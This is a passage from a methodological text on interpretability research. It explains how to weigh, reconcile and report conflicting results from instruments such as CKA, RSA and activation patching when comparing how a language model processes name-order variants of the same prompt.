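Schupbach replies that independence is the wrong requirement. On this account, a new instrument adds support if the favoured claim predicts that it will show a difference and a remaining rival explanation predicts that it won't. For example, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, he wondered whether something about pollen caused it. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. The experiments shared most of their equipment and conditions, so their errors were far from independent, but the minerals still added a lot of support because they ruled out explanations that depended on living matter.

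Suppose CKA shows a difference on the Mary prompts, and the main rival explanation is that name swaps and rewordings differ in length. Rerunning CKA on prompts of equal length can rule that out, but running RSA on the original prompts can't. So repeating one instrument with better prompts may add more than using a second instrument.

This reply works only for rivals that someone has thought of. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes a similar point about theoretical models. If a result still holds when one assumption is changed, it didn't need that assumption, but it may still depend on a false assumption that all the models share. The paper treats independence as something researchers achieve by varying assumptions, not a condition they must meet before agreement has any value.

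Listing each instrument's assumptions makes it easier to see which assumptions still need varying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists them for common methods. Patching, for example, assumes that the replacement doesn't activate a dormant pathway. CKA and RSA don't need that assumption, so patching introduces a new source of error while avoiding some of theirs.

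Lamsiyah and colleagues use the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ to illustrate the problem. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for ABBA prompts and −1 for BABA prompts, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second coordinate, which is always 0. If a researcher replaces only the part of the ABBA activation along $v$ with its BABA value, the activation changes by $(-1,-1,0)$. The second coordinate moves to −1 and the output changes, although name order never affects the output in the unpatched model. Replacing the whole activation avoids this error because the second coordinate stays at 0.

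### Measuring errors with control pairs

Researchers can also answer the objection by measuring how often instruments err together on positive and negative controls, where the right answer is known. Two rewordings of the same ABBA prompt can serve as a negative control. Positive controls are harder to obtain, and the safest come from a model deliberately trained to use two routes.

The researcher runs each instrument on the controls with the same settings and threshold as in the main study. Each control here is a set of prompt pairs, because CKA and RSA need many prompts for one reading. Suppose there are 200 positive and 200 negative control sets, and CKA, RSA and patching each indicate a difference on 160 of the positive sets and 40 of the negative ones.

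| Instruments reporting a difference | Positive controls | Negative controls | Likelihood ratio | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA alone | 160 | 40 | 4.0 | 80% |
| CKA and RSA | 152 | 32 | 4.8 | 83% |
| CKA and patching | 131 | 12 | 10.9 | 92% |
| Any two, if they were independent | 128 | 8 | 16.0 | 94% |

RSA is as accurate as patching here, but its agreement with CKA adds much less evidence than patching's does. RSA and CKA both depend on how the same activations are arranged, so RSA repeats 32 of CKA's 40 false alarms, while patching repeats only 12. These counts are invented, but a researcher can collect real ones without settling any philosophical question about independence.

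With few controls, the estimates are rough. If an instrument reports a difference on 16 of 20 positive controls and 4 of 20 negative ones, its likelihood ratio is 4, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 9.9. Three independent instruments with these same results give combined odds of 64 to 1, but the odds could be anywhere from 13 to 1 to 306 to 1. With 200 controls of each kind, that range narrows to between about 39 to 1 and 105 to 1. An instrument with no false alarms in 20 negative controls could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

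The controls also have to resemble the main comparison. An instrument may easily distinguish a prompt about Mary from a request to repeat the word "Mary", yet miss a subtle difference in the order of names. Its hit rate on the easy control would overstate how often it can detect the kind of difference in the Mary study. The most useful positive controls are pairs of prompts that differ by about as much as the researcher expects the real prompts to differ.

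When the right answer isn't known, researchers can check instruments against an outside criterion. Holmström and colleagues used each model's performance on a task in other languages after training on English examples. One measure based on neighbouring activations had a rank correlation of 0.90 with this performance, while CKA had no association with it. The researchers don't treat performance as the true answer, because it also depends on things like vocabulary and training data. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on CKA in comparisons of this kind.

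### A matrix of instruments and prompt contrasts

Control pairs show whether instruments can detect a difference, but not whether two instruments agree because of name order in particular. Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed the same problem in psychology in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, arguing that a test score reflects both the trait it should measure and the method of measurement. In one data set that they re-examined, the method mattered far more than the trait. Peer ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

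To separate the two, they measure several traits with several methods and correlate all the results. When comparing prompts, the contrasts are the traits and the instruments are the methods. Suppose a researcher studies two contrasts, name order and tense ("gave" against "gives"), using 100 templates with 100 prompt pairs each. Each instrument gives one excess per template for each contrast. Each contrast needs its own paraphrases, because subtracting the same baseline from both would by itself create a correlation between them.

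The table shows invented correlations across templates. Values in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure how closely an instrument's results on one half of the prompts match its results on the other half.

| | Order, CKA | Tense, CKA | Order, RSA | Tense, RSA | Order, patching | Tense, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, CKA | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Tense, CKA | 0.56 | (0.90) | | | | |
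| Order, RSA | 0.85 | 0.55 | (0.91) | | | |
| Tense, RSA | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.57 | (0.89) | | |
| Order, patching | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.08 | (0.80) | |
| Tense, patching | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

Campbell and Fiske have four criteria:

- **Two instruments should agree on the same contrast.** All these correlations are clearly above zero. They are about 0.85 for CKA with RSA and 0.41 for either of them with patching.
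- **They should agree more on the same contrast than on different ones.** CKA and patching correlate at 0.42 on name order, but CKA on name order and patching on tense correlate at only 0.07.
- **The contrast should matter more than the instrument.** CKA fails this when paired with patching. Its name-order readings correlate more strongly with its own tense readings (0.56) than with patching's name-order readings (0.42). Campbell and Fiske found such failures typical in psychology.
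- **The contrasts should be related in the same way under every instrument.** Testing this takes at least three contrasts, since two have only one relationship to compare.

The correlation between CKA and RSA on name order is twice that between CKA and patching, but CKA and RSA also agree when they measure different contrasts. Campbell and Fiske recommend looking at how far agreement on the same trait exceeds agreement on different traits. That gap is about 0.30 for CKA and RSA and 0.33 for CKA and patching, so most of the extra agreement between CKA and RSA comes from what the two instruments have in common. With 100 templates, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% interval from about 0.24 to 0.57, so the difference between the gaps is too small to interpret.

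Shared methods still cause this problem in AI benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Some benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

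Existing benchmarks don't combine every concept with every method, so Desai and colleagues averaged the correlations within and between groups of benchmarks, and used the full design only where enough combinations existed. They also resampled whole families of models, because related models have similar scores. If one instrument works for only some contrasts, the Mary researcher can do the same, but resample whole templates instead of model families.

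The choice of what to correlate can also create agreement. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic methods for scoring psychological traits in online posts. Their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06 across posts, but the methods agreed much better on which traits were high or low within a post. The paper concludes that they measure the same traits on different scales, but shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation across posts, so that can't explain the 0.06. The better agreement within posts could arise because both methods score some traits higher than others in almost every post. Similarly, two instruments could both show more change at layer 17 than at layer 1 in every template, yet disagree about which templates show a difference due to name order.

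## What follows when instruments disagree

Suppose instead that the planned analysis of the Mary prompts gives conflicting results. The average excess in cosine distance at layer 17 is 0.022 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.030), which passes the plan's test for a difference, but CKA at the same layer shows no clear excess. The plan limits what the researcher may claim from these results, but it doesn't explain why they conflict.

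The researcher should first check that the instruments really disagree. On the multiverse scale, where 0 is the effect of rewording and 1 is the effect of switching to an unrelated pair, suppose cosine similarity gives 0.18 with a standard error of 0.03, and CKA gives 0.09 with a standard error of 0.06. Only the cosine reading is clearly above zero, but both readings are compatible with the same value, because the gap between them is 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.07 if their errors are independent. Since the readings share prompts, their errors may not be independent, so it is better to estimate the gap's standard error by resampling the templates and recomputing the gap each time.

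In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit for subject–verb agreement works better on nouns about as common as those they used to find it. In Pythia-410m, the advantage was 1.9 percentage points with resample ablation, which was significant, and 0.2 points with zero ablation, which wasn't. A direct comparison of the two ablations gave p = 0.22, so they didn't conclude that the ablations disagree.

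### Five causes, in the order to check them

If the gap is real, the researcher can work through these explanations:

1. The instruments have different estimands. Write down what each would return with unlimited data, and ask whether one model could produce both results. A model that adds the same vector to every BABA activation would, because CKA ignores that vector and cosine similarity doesn't. To check, move every BABA activation by the average difference between the two name orders, do the same for the rewordings, and recompute the cosine excess. If it disappears, a shared shift explains the conflict.
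2. One instrument is too weak to detect the difference. Run it on positive controls that differ by about as much as the other instrument reports, or add a known difference to real activations and see how often it registers.
3. One reading is an artefact of the procedure. Change the suspected part and keep the prompts and the question the same, for example by using rewordings of equal length or a dictionary with another seed. An artefact will change with the procedure, and it will often show up on negative controls too.
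4. The instruments describe the model at different levels. One may list attention heads while another lists the connections between heads. Convert both readings to the same level, for instance by replacing each connection with the heads it joins, and compare again.
5. There is a real difference, but only at one level. Exchange the part that differs between the two conditions. If connections found on ABBA prompts fail on BABA prompts, while connections found on paraphrases work, the difference matters even if the heads are identical.

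The early checks take little work, since comparing estimands needs little more than the formulas, while exchanging parts needs new experiments. Following this order also prevents researchers from mistaking a weak instrument at one level for a real difference confined to another, which is easy to do.

Some experiments, by design, reveal little about whether two prompts reach an answer by the same route. If the researcher replaces the whole residual stream at "to" near the end of the model, the BABA activation will lead to "Mary" just as the ABBA one does, because the outputs match. To test the route, the researcher has to exchange something smaller and earlier, such as the output of one head.

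### Which question each method answers

Many conflicts end at the first check. Joshi and colleagues place their distinction between observations and interventions on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which adds a third rung for counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher one. Applied to the Mary prompts, their analysis gives:

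| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier can read name order from the activations | Whether the model uses that information |
| Activation patching | Replacing this activation changes the answer, on average over the tested prompts | Whether the model needs this component, or others could do the same |
| Circuit discovery | Ablating these connections changes the answer, for the chosen ablation | Whether other circuits would do as well |
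| Sparse autoencoder | A few of these features rebuild the activation | Whether a different dictionary would rebuild it equally well |
| Automatic label | The description predicts when the feature is active | What the feature does in the model |
| Steering (adding a direction to the activations) | The direction can change the answer | Whether the model normally uses it |

A probe that detects name order at layer 17 doesn't conflict with a patching experiment that shows no effect there, because the information may be present at that layer without the model using it.

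Even two patching experiments can have different estimands. Suppose two heads each copy "Mary" to the last position and either is enough. Ablating one changes nothing, because the other still copies the name, but restoring one in a run on a corrupted prompt brings the answer back. The head looks irrelevant in the first experiment and decisive in the second because ablation tests whether it is necessary and restoration tests whether it is sufficient. If the model needs both heads, ablating one removes the answer and restoring only one does not bring it back. *Interpretability in the Wild* found redundant heads in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

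Joshi and colleagues class "the model needed this head for this prompt" as a counterfactual claim, which averaged patching results can't establish. This seems too strict for a single prompt, because a network is deterministic and a researcher can rerun the same prompt without the head. But they are right that the claim is incomplete until the researcher says what stays fixed. The model still gives the same answer if the backup heads can respond to the ablation, but it may not if the researcher holds them at their original values.

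In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the result doesn't show that half the findings are wrong. Because of this loose wording, two papers can appear to disagree about whether a model "represents" name order when one used a probe and the other used patching.

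### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a conflict between the structure of circuits and their function. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences of random words. Each sequence had five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, so the correct continuation was the target. All the words in a sequence came from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length, or from a control mix of all four. The copying task is the same for rare and common words, so there was no obvious reason for a model to use different mechanisms.

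Three circuit searches per model and condition, each with new words, gave 75 circuits. All the searches used ACDC with resample ablation, and each model had a single threshold for all conditions.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated searches within one band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models and could suggest that rare and common words have their own circuits, but most of the mismatch between bands also appeared between searches on the same band.

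To test what the connections do, they took the ones that appeared in all five conditions as a universal core. They then added the connections unique to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Jaccard index within a band | Jaccard index between bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
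| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The gain on other frequency bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band. Adding the same number of random connections gained only 1 to 3 points. Only about 1% of the band-specific connections appeared in all three searches.

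The universal core alone had 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four models above 70M. This is probably because the models contain redundant connections and each search keeps a different selection of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result phantom specialization, a difference in structure with no matching difference in function.

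A search with EAP-IG, which selected many different connections, gave a similar result. Its circuits were at most 4.6 points more accurate on their own band. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer, with 94% to 99% of the gain carrying over.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. One test replaced the activation at the last position with one from a sequence in another band that had a different target. In models larger than 70M, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, just as it did when both sequences came from the same band. But this result is for the layer where the replacement worked best, which was the last layer in the three smallest models. By that layer, the activation largely holds the answer, so the test shows little about how the model found it.

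Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words had more connections. Their second task is consistent with this explanation, since circuits for rare nouns weren't consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, "interchangeable" is too strong a word for individual circuits when the gap can reach 20 points.

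They also found one genuine effect of frequency. When they decoded the residual stream layer by layer, the models settled on rare words later, at 78% to 90% of their depth versus 61% to 72% for common words. The final answers were still correct. The difference is confined to one level, since frequency changes the timing but leaves the copying circuits largely interchangeable.

### How the evaluation changed the result

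The same circuit can score very differently depending on what the researcher leaves intact. Suppose a head has 50 outgoing connections and the circuit includes one of them. An edge-level evaluation keeps that one and ablates the other 49, while a source-level evaluation keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

The universal core scored higher at source level than at edge level, by 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model and 22 points in the 70M model. The two scores measure different things, and a researcher who reports the source-level score as the accuracy of the selected connections greatly overstates that accuracy. In a comparison of name orders, source-level evaluation could hide a difference between incomplete ABBA and BABA circuits by making both look sufficient.

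Differences between ablation methods are harder to interpret. With resample ablation, band-specific connections helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a significant difference in every model. With zero ablation the advantage nearly vanished, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resample ablation probably produced it. However, zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so little advantage could have appeared there. With mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was about 5 to 7 points, which is larger than with resample ablation but not significant, so a weak effect of frequency remains possible.

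### Would the method have found two routes?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control to rule out a weak instrument. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a single token at the start of the prompt sets which rule applies. One rule requires the model to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, and the other requires it to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

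Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked the routes directly by ablating parts of each model. In six of the seven, ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the feedforward layers did the opposite.

The same search then separated the two routes in all six models. Circuits for the same route had an average Jaccard index of 0.79. Circuits for different routes averaged 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Connections specific to one route did not help on the other. A circuit for one route scored about 58% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

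This shows that the method detects a large separation, with one route through attention and the other through feedforward layers, but two routes for the Mary prompts would probably share most of their components. According to the power calculation, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting smaller advantages. The searches also made a single decision about each connection for all token positions, so they couldn't detect bands that use the same connection at different positions.

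### Why Mahale found almost no functional agreement

Mahale's circuits for the Mary task, found under thousands of combinations of settings, seem to contradict this. Two circuits agreed on whether a given prompt came out right or wrong only 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The circuits had a kappa of 0.015. Mahale argues that if the searches had returned equivalent circuits, those circuits would be functionally interchangeable, and that a kappa this low shows they aren't.

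The studies differ in several ways:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a random word | Choosing the right name |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency, with fixed settings | The settings, such as ablation, metric and threshold |
| Functional test | Accuracy on another condition's prompts | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right |
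| Average circuit accuracy | 88% to 96% above 70M | 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |

A circuit has to perform the task before anyone can ask how it does so. The least accurate circuits were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between two names, so we shouldn't expect them to succeed on the same prompts. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the circuit sizes with high accuracy, so poor circuits can't fully explain the disagreement.

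The functional test probably explains more. Suppose two circuits each get 900 of 1,000 prompts right and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on about 820 prompts, and kappa will be zero. Either could still replace the other without lowering average accuracy, so they would pass a transfer test. Kappa measures whether two circuits fail on the same prompts, while a transfer test measures whether a circuit found in one condition works in another.

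Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared circuits on individual examples. In the models above 70M, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of the examples. Circuits with the same average accuracies would agree on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated, so the kappas in this study may also be close to zero. If they are, the two studies don't conflict on this point.

Kappa is meaningful only when both circuits are scored on the same prompts. In Mahale's study, the random seed selects the prompts, so recomputing kappa for pairs that share a seed would be a useful check. A more decisive experiment would run the transfer test on the accurate circuits from two different settings.

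The first design is closer to the Mary study because the researcher fixes the settings and changes the prompts. But unlike word frequency, name order changes the structure of the sentence, so broad transfer between frequency bands gives little reason to expect broad transfer between name orders.

### One head, two kinds of input

Franco and colleagues provide direct evidence on name order. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run, without ablation:

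1. Start from a head that affects the answer, and find the token it attends to.
2. Split the activations it reads into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the directions to which the head responds. Each piece is a candidate signal.
3. Remove the most important candidates one at a time until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed pieces are the signals that caused it to attend there.
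4. Repeat for the heads that sent those signals.

They traced prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, then clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by name order, as mentioned earlier. The 15 wordings serve as a paraphrase baseline, so name order changes the circuit more than rewording does in this model.

The two clusters share many components. One of them, head 9 in layer 9, copies the right name to the output for either order, but the signals that reach it at the last token have a negative cosine similarity between the two orders. In the BABA example, "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly", the receiver, as the second item in a pair, and head 9 attends to that name. In an ABBA prompt, the receiver comes first, so this cue can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about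 parallel structure.

An instrument that lists heads would largely show the same route for ABBA and BABA prompts, while one that compares signals would show different routes. The instruments disagree because they describe the model at different levels, and the difference in signals appears to be real. The descriptions of the signals are less certain. A language model wrote them, only 63% of the GPT-2 signals passed a test of whether their descriptions fit, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. They also compared only one representative circuit per cluster. A researcher could test whether the difference affects the model's answer by inserting the ABBA signals into head 9 on BABA prompts and comparing the result with that of inserting signals from another BABA wording.

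Two instruments give similarly conflicting results when researchers compare prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. Yang, Li and colleagues found that the two styles share 73% of the heads whose output names the task. They cite earlier work by Davidson and colleagues on function vectors, which are activations that trigger a task when a researcher inserts them into another prompt. Davidson and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors were mostly different for the two styles.

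These results estimate different quantities because one study selected heads by the words their output decodes to and the other by the output's effect. Yang, Li and colleagues' rule was also lenient, since a head qualified if at least one of its top ten words named the task on at least 10% of prompts.

Their patching experiment with bare prompts such as "Japan:" supports a shared mechanism. Inserting the shared heads' average output improved accuracy by similar amounts whichever prompt style the output came from, while output recorded from a related task, naming the currency, didn't have this effect. But the shared heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance across 17 tasks, so there may be other heads that only one style uses.

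The control also shows why overlap between heads isn't enough. Related tasks share many heads, but the same head can carry different information, as with head 9 in GPT-2 small. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, produces words like "cities" for questions about capitals and "companies" for questions about manufacturers.

### What "no difference found" permits

To support a claim of sameness, the researcher needs a stated limit $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. Equivalence testing assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. For an estimate $\hat\Delta$ with standard error $SE$, the researcher concludes at the 5% level that the difference is smaller than $\delta$ if

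$$\frac{\delta-\hat\Delta}{SE}>1.645 .$$

In the Mary plan, $\delta$ is 0.012 and the standard error is 0.004, so the estimate must be below about 0.005. The plan requires the whole 95% interval to lie below 0.012, which is slightly stricter. If a difference in either direction would matter, the researcher runs a second test against $-\delta$ and needs both to succeed. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

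This test is needed even when power is high. Suppose the standard error is 0.008, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.020. An estimate of 0.012 isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.025, so the researcher can't rule out 0.020.

The conclusion also depends on $\delta$, the smallest difference that matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues give 95% intervals for the share of each gain that carries over to other bands. Converted roughly into accuracy, the intervals allow same-band advantages of up to about 2 points in the 410M model and 4.5 points in the 1.4B model. All five models would pass as equivalent if $\delta$ were 5 points, but none would if it were 2. If an advantage is significantly above zero and significantly below $\delta$, the researcher should report a real but negligible difference.

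An instrument that always returned zero would pass every equivalence test. CKA would also pass if the name swap only added the same vector to every activation, however large that vector was. An equivalence result is therefore informative only if the instrument has also detected a positive control, and it applies only to the quantity that instrument estimates. If CKA passes the equivalence test in the Mary study, the researcher can report that name order changes the arrangement of the activations at layer 17 by less than a stated amount beyond the effect of rewording. This doesn't contradict the cosine result, because cosine distance measures a different quantity.

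### Why a vote or an average doesn't settle it

CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all ignore a shared shift, so their readings would be the same if the shift were ten times larger. If cosine similarity shows a difference and these three don't, a researcher who goes with the majority would conclude that the two prompts take the same route, even though the difference could be such a shift.

Voting also gives weak instruments as much influence as strong ones. Suppose a patching experiment detects 90% of real differences and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, while three other instruments each detect 30% and have a false-alarm rate of 20%. If only the patching experiment detects a difference, its result has a likelihood ratio of $0.90/0.02=45$, and each of the other results has a likelihood ratio of $0.70/0.80$, or about 0.88. If the instruments' errors are independent and the prior odds are even,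 the combined odds are about 30 to 1 in favour of a difference, although the vote is three to one against it.

Averaging has the same problem and adds another. Suppose the scaled excesses are 0.18 for cosine similarity, 0.02 for CKA, 0.01 for RSA and −0.01 for Procrustes distance. There is a clear difference of the kind cosine similarity measures and almost none of the kind the other three measure, but the average, 0.05, would suggest a slight difference of every kind. Averaging also requires a common unit, which a probe's accuracy and a patching effect don't have.

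Voting works for repeated runs of one instrument, because the runs estimate the same quantity and differ mainly by noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per condition and keeping the connections that most of them find. In their data, this raised accuracy by about 5 points and barely changed how well the connections transferred between bands.

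## How to report several instruments

Readers can weigh the Mary researcher's conflicting readings only if they know which instruments the researcher ran, when each was chosen, and how often each is wrong. Without that information, people tend to choose among readings by habit, as a study of an older family of explanation methods found.

### How data scientists chose between explanations

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another.

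Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. When the explanations disagreed, participants usually preferred one because its method had better theory or was newer (33%), because it matched their intuition (32%), or because they associated the methods LIME and SHAP with tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves testing the explanation against the model.

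The paper also reports that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work. Of these, seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the interview figure as "84% of users" from a large study, but it was 21 of 25 interviewees.

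Later work has responded to disagreement between explanation methods in several ways. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree more, but this agreement is no longer good evidence that the explanations are right. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where the known causes of disagreement have little effect, and *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as information that users should be able to explore.

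When two methods disagree, the most useful guidance for reporting is a short protocol in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Researchers check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare the methods' baselines and definitions, and measure each method's approximation error. They should report a substantive disagreement only if these checks don't explain the difference.

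### What to include

A full report covers:

- every instrument the researcher ran, including abandoned ones, and why they abandoned them;
- when they chose each instrument, relative to the results;
- the primary instrument and the reason for choosing it;
- each reading with its uncertainty, its paraphrase baseline and its performance on controls;
- failed and discarded runs, counted separately for each setting;
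- any conflict that affects the main claim, stated in the abstract.

Mahale's circuit study does most of this. It gives the discard rate for each metric and discloses that one search objective never ran. The log of deviations records whether Mahale made each decision before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale also drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each direction the results could take.

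In one preregistered result, claims about circuits differed more often than the circuits' behaviour did. The pooled gap was 0.33, against a threshold of 0.10, but among circuits of equal size it missed the threshold at six of ten sizes. Mahale reports both results together because the pooled one alone would be misleading. However, the abstract gives the 59.4% disagreement that remains after fixing the metric without mentioning that a single metric dominates this figure.

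Conflicts between instruments can also end up in footnotes, as in Trott, where one mentions that the two measures of attention disagreed about where certain heads are. Someone who reads only the abstract learns that positions were less consistent across models, but not that the positional results depend on the measure.

### A sample report

Suppose the researcher runs the preregistered plan on 2,000 new pairs and adds activation patching because the planned readings conflict. All readings are on the multiverse scale, where 0 is the value for a rewording and 1 is the value for an unrelated pair. The plan's cosine distance limit of 0.012 is 0.10 on this scale.

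> **Does name order change the route to "Mary"?**
>
> **Abstract.** We compared ABBA and BABA prompts with matched outputs in one 24-layer model. Our primary instrument, cosine distance at layer 17, was larger after a name swap than after a rewording (by 0.18, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.25). The other instruments disagreed. CKA showed no difference above our limit of 0.10, feature overlap showed a large one (0.42), and patching showed a small one (0.06). A shift common to all BABA activations explains most of the gap between cosine distance and CKA. We cannot explain the large difference in feature overlap, and we draw no conclusion about whether the model uses a different route.
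>
> **Methods.** We fixed the prompts, the exclusions and the first three instruments in advance. We made cosine distance primary because it registers a shared shift, which later heads could use. We had already seen it show a large difference on 100 other pairs. We added patching after seeing the planned results, but wrote down the procedure before running it. Patching replaces the attention output at "to" in layer 17 and measures the change in the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The plan set a limit only for cosine distance, and we applied the same limit to the other instruments afterwards.

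| Instrument | Chosen | Rewording | Name swap | Unrelated pair | Scaled excess (95% interval) | Detected on positive controls | False alarms on negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, layer 17 (primary) | In the plan | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.160 | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.25) | 85% | 10% |
| CKA distance, layer 17 | In the plan | 0.120 | 0.128 | 0.520 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | 80% | 20% |
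| Feature overlap (one minus Jaccard), layer 12, median of five dictionaries | In the plan | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.53) | 90% | 45% |
| Patching, layer 17 | After the other three | 0.20 | 0.32 | 2.20 | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 80% | 20% |

> **Conflicts.** When we removed the average shift between the name orders, and did the same for the rewordings, the cosine reading fell from 0.18 to 0.03, close to the CKA reading. Feature overlap ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 across the five dictionaries, so its size depends heavily on the training seed, but even the lowest value is well above the CKA reading. We measured the overlap at a different layer, where we ran no other instrument. Patching tested one layer's attention output, so other components may use the shift.
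>
> **Abandoned and discarded runs.** Before writing the plan, we computed 96 similarity readings and three dictionary overlaps on the earlier pairs, all of which are in the repository. We dropped RSA and Procrustes distance because, like CKA, they are unaffected by the average shift. We replaced 14 templates that gave too few matched pairs, 11 because of the name swaps and 3 because of the rewordings. We also abandoned a circuit search. It found no circuit that met its threshold in 3 of 20 runs with resample ablation and in 16 of 20 with mean ablation.

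The control columns show how strongly a positive result from each instrument supports a real difference. Feature overlap gives the largest reading, but it is also positive on 45% of the negative controls, so a positive result only doubles the odds of a real difference (0.90/0.45). A positive result from cosine distance multiplies those odds by 8.5.

The three columns of raw values let readers check the scaling. Khaous and Wisniewski explain that the ends of such a scale should be controls, because if two of the models being compared defined the unit, researchers would be measuring the effect as a fraction of itself.

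A researcher could summarise this table in very different ways:

| Misleading summary | Accurate summary |
|---|---|
| The model processes the two name orders differently. Swapping the names changed which features were active significantly more than rewording did, and activation patching confirmed a causal effect on the answer. | Swapping the names shifted the activations at layer 17 more than rewording did, but barely changed how the prompts are arranged. Feature overlap gave a much larger difference, which we cannot explain. Patching, which we added after seeing these results, found an effect on the answer below our limit. |

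Each statement in the misleading summary is defensible by itself, but the summary leaves out CKA and the size of the patching effect, and the word "confirmed" suggests that the researcher had planned the patching test. Someone could use the same table to write the opposite summary, that CKA showed no difference and patching showed a negligible one, so the route is the same.

### Wording the claim

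| Case | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Agreement planned in advance | "Before seeing any results, we predicted that CKA and patching would both show a difference. Both did. They gave a false alarm together on 12 of 200 negative controls." |
| Agreement found afterwards | "Two of the seven instruments we ran show a difference. We noticed this after seeing all seven results and have not tested it on new prompts." |
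| Explained conflict | "Cosine distance shows a difference and CKA does not. Removing a shift common to all BABA activations lowered the cosine reading from 0.18 to 0.03. We claim a shared shift, and no change in arrangement above 0.10." |
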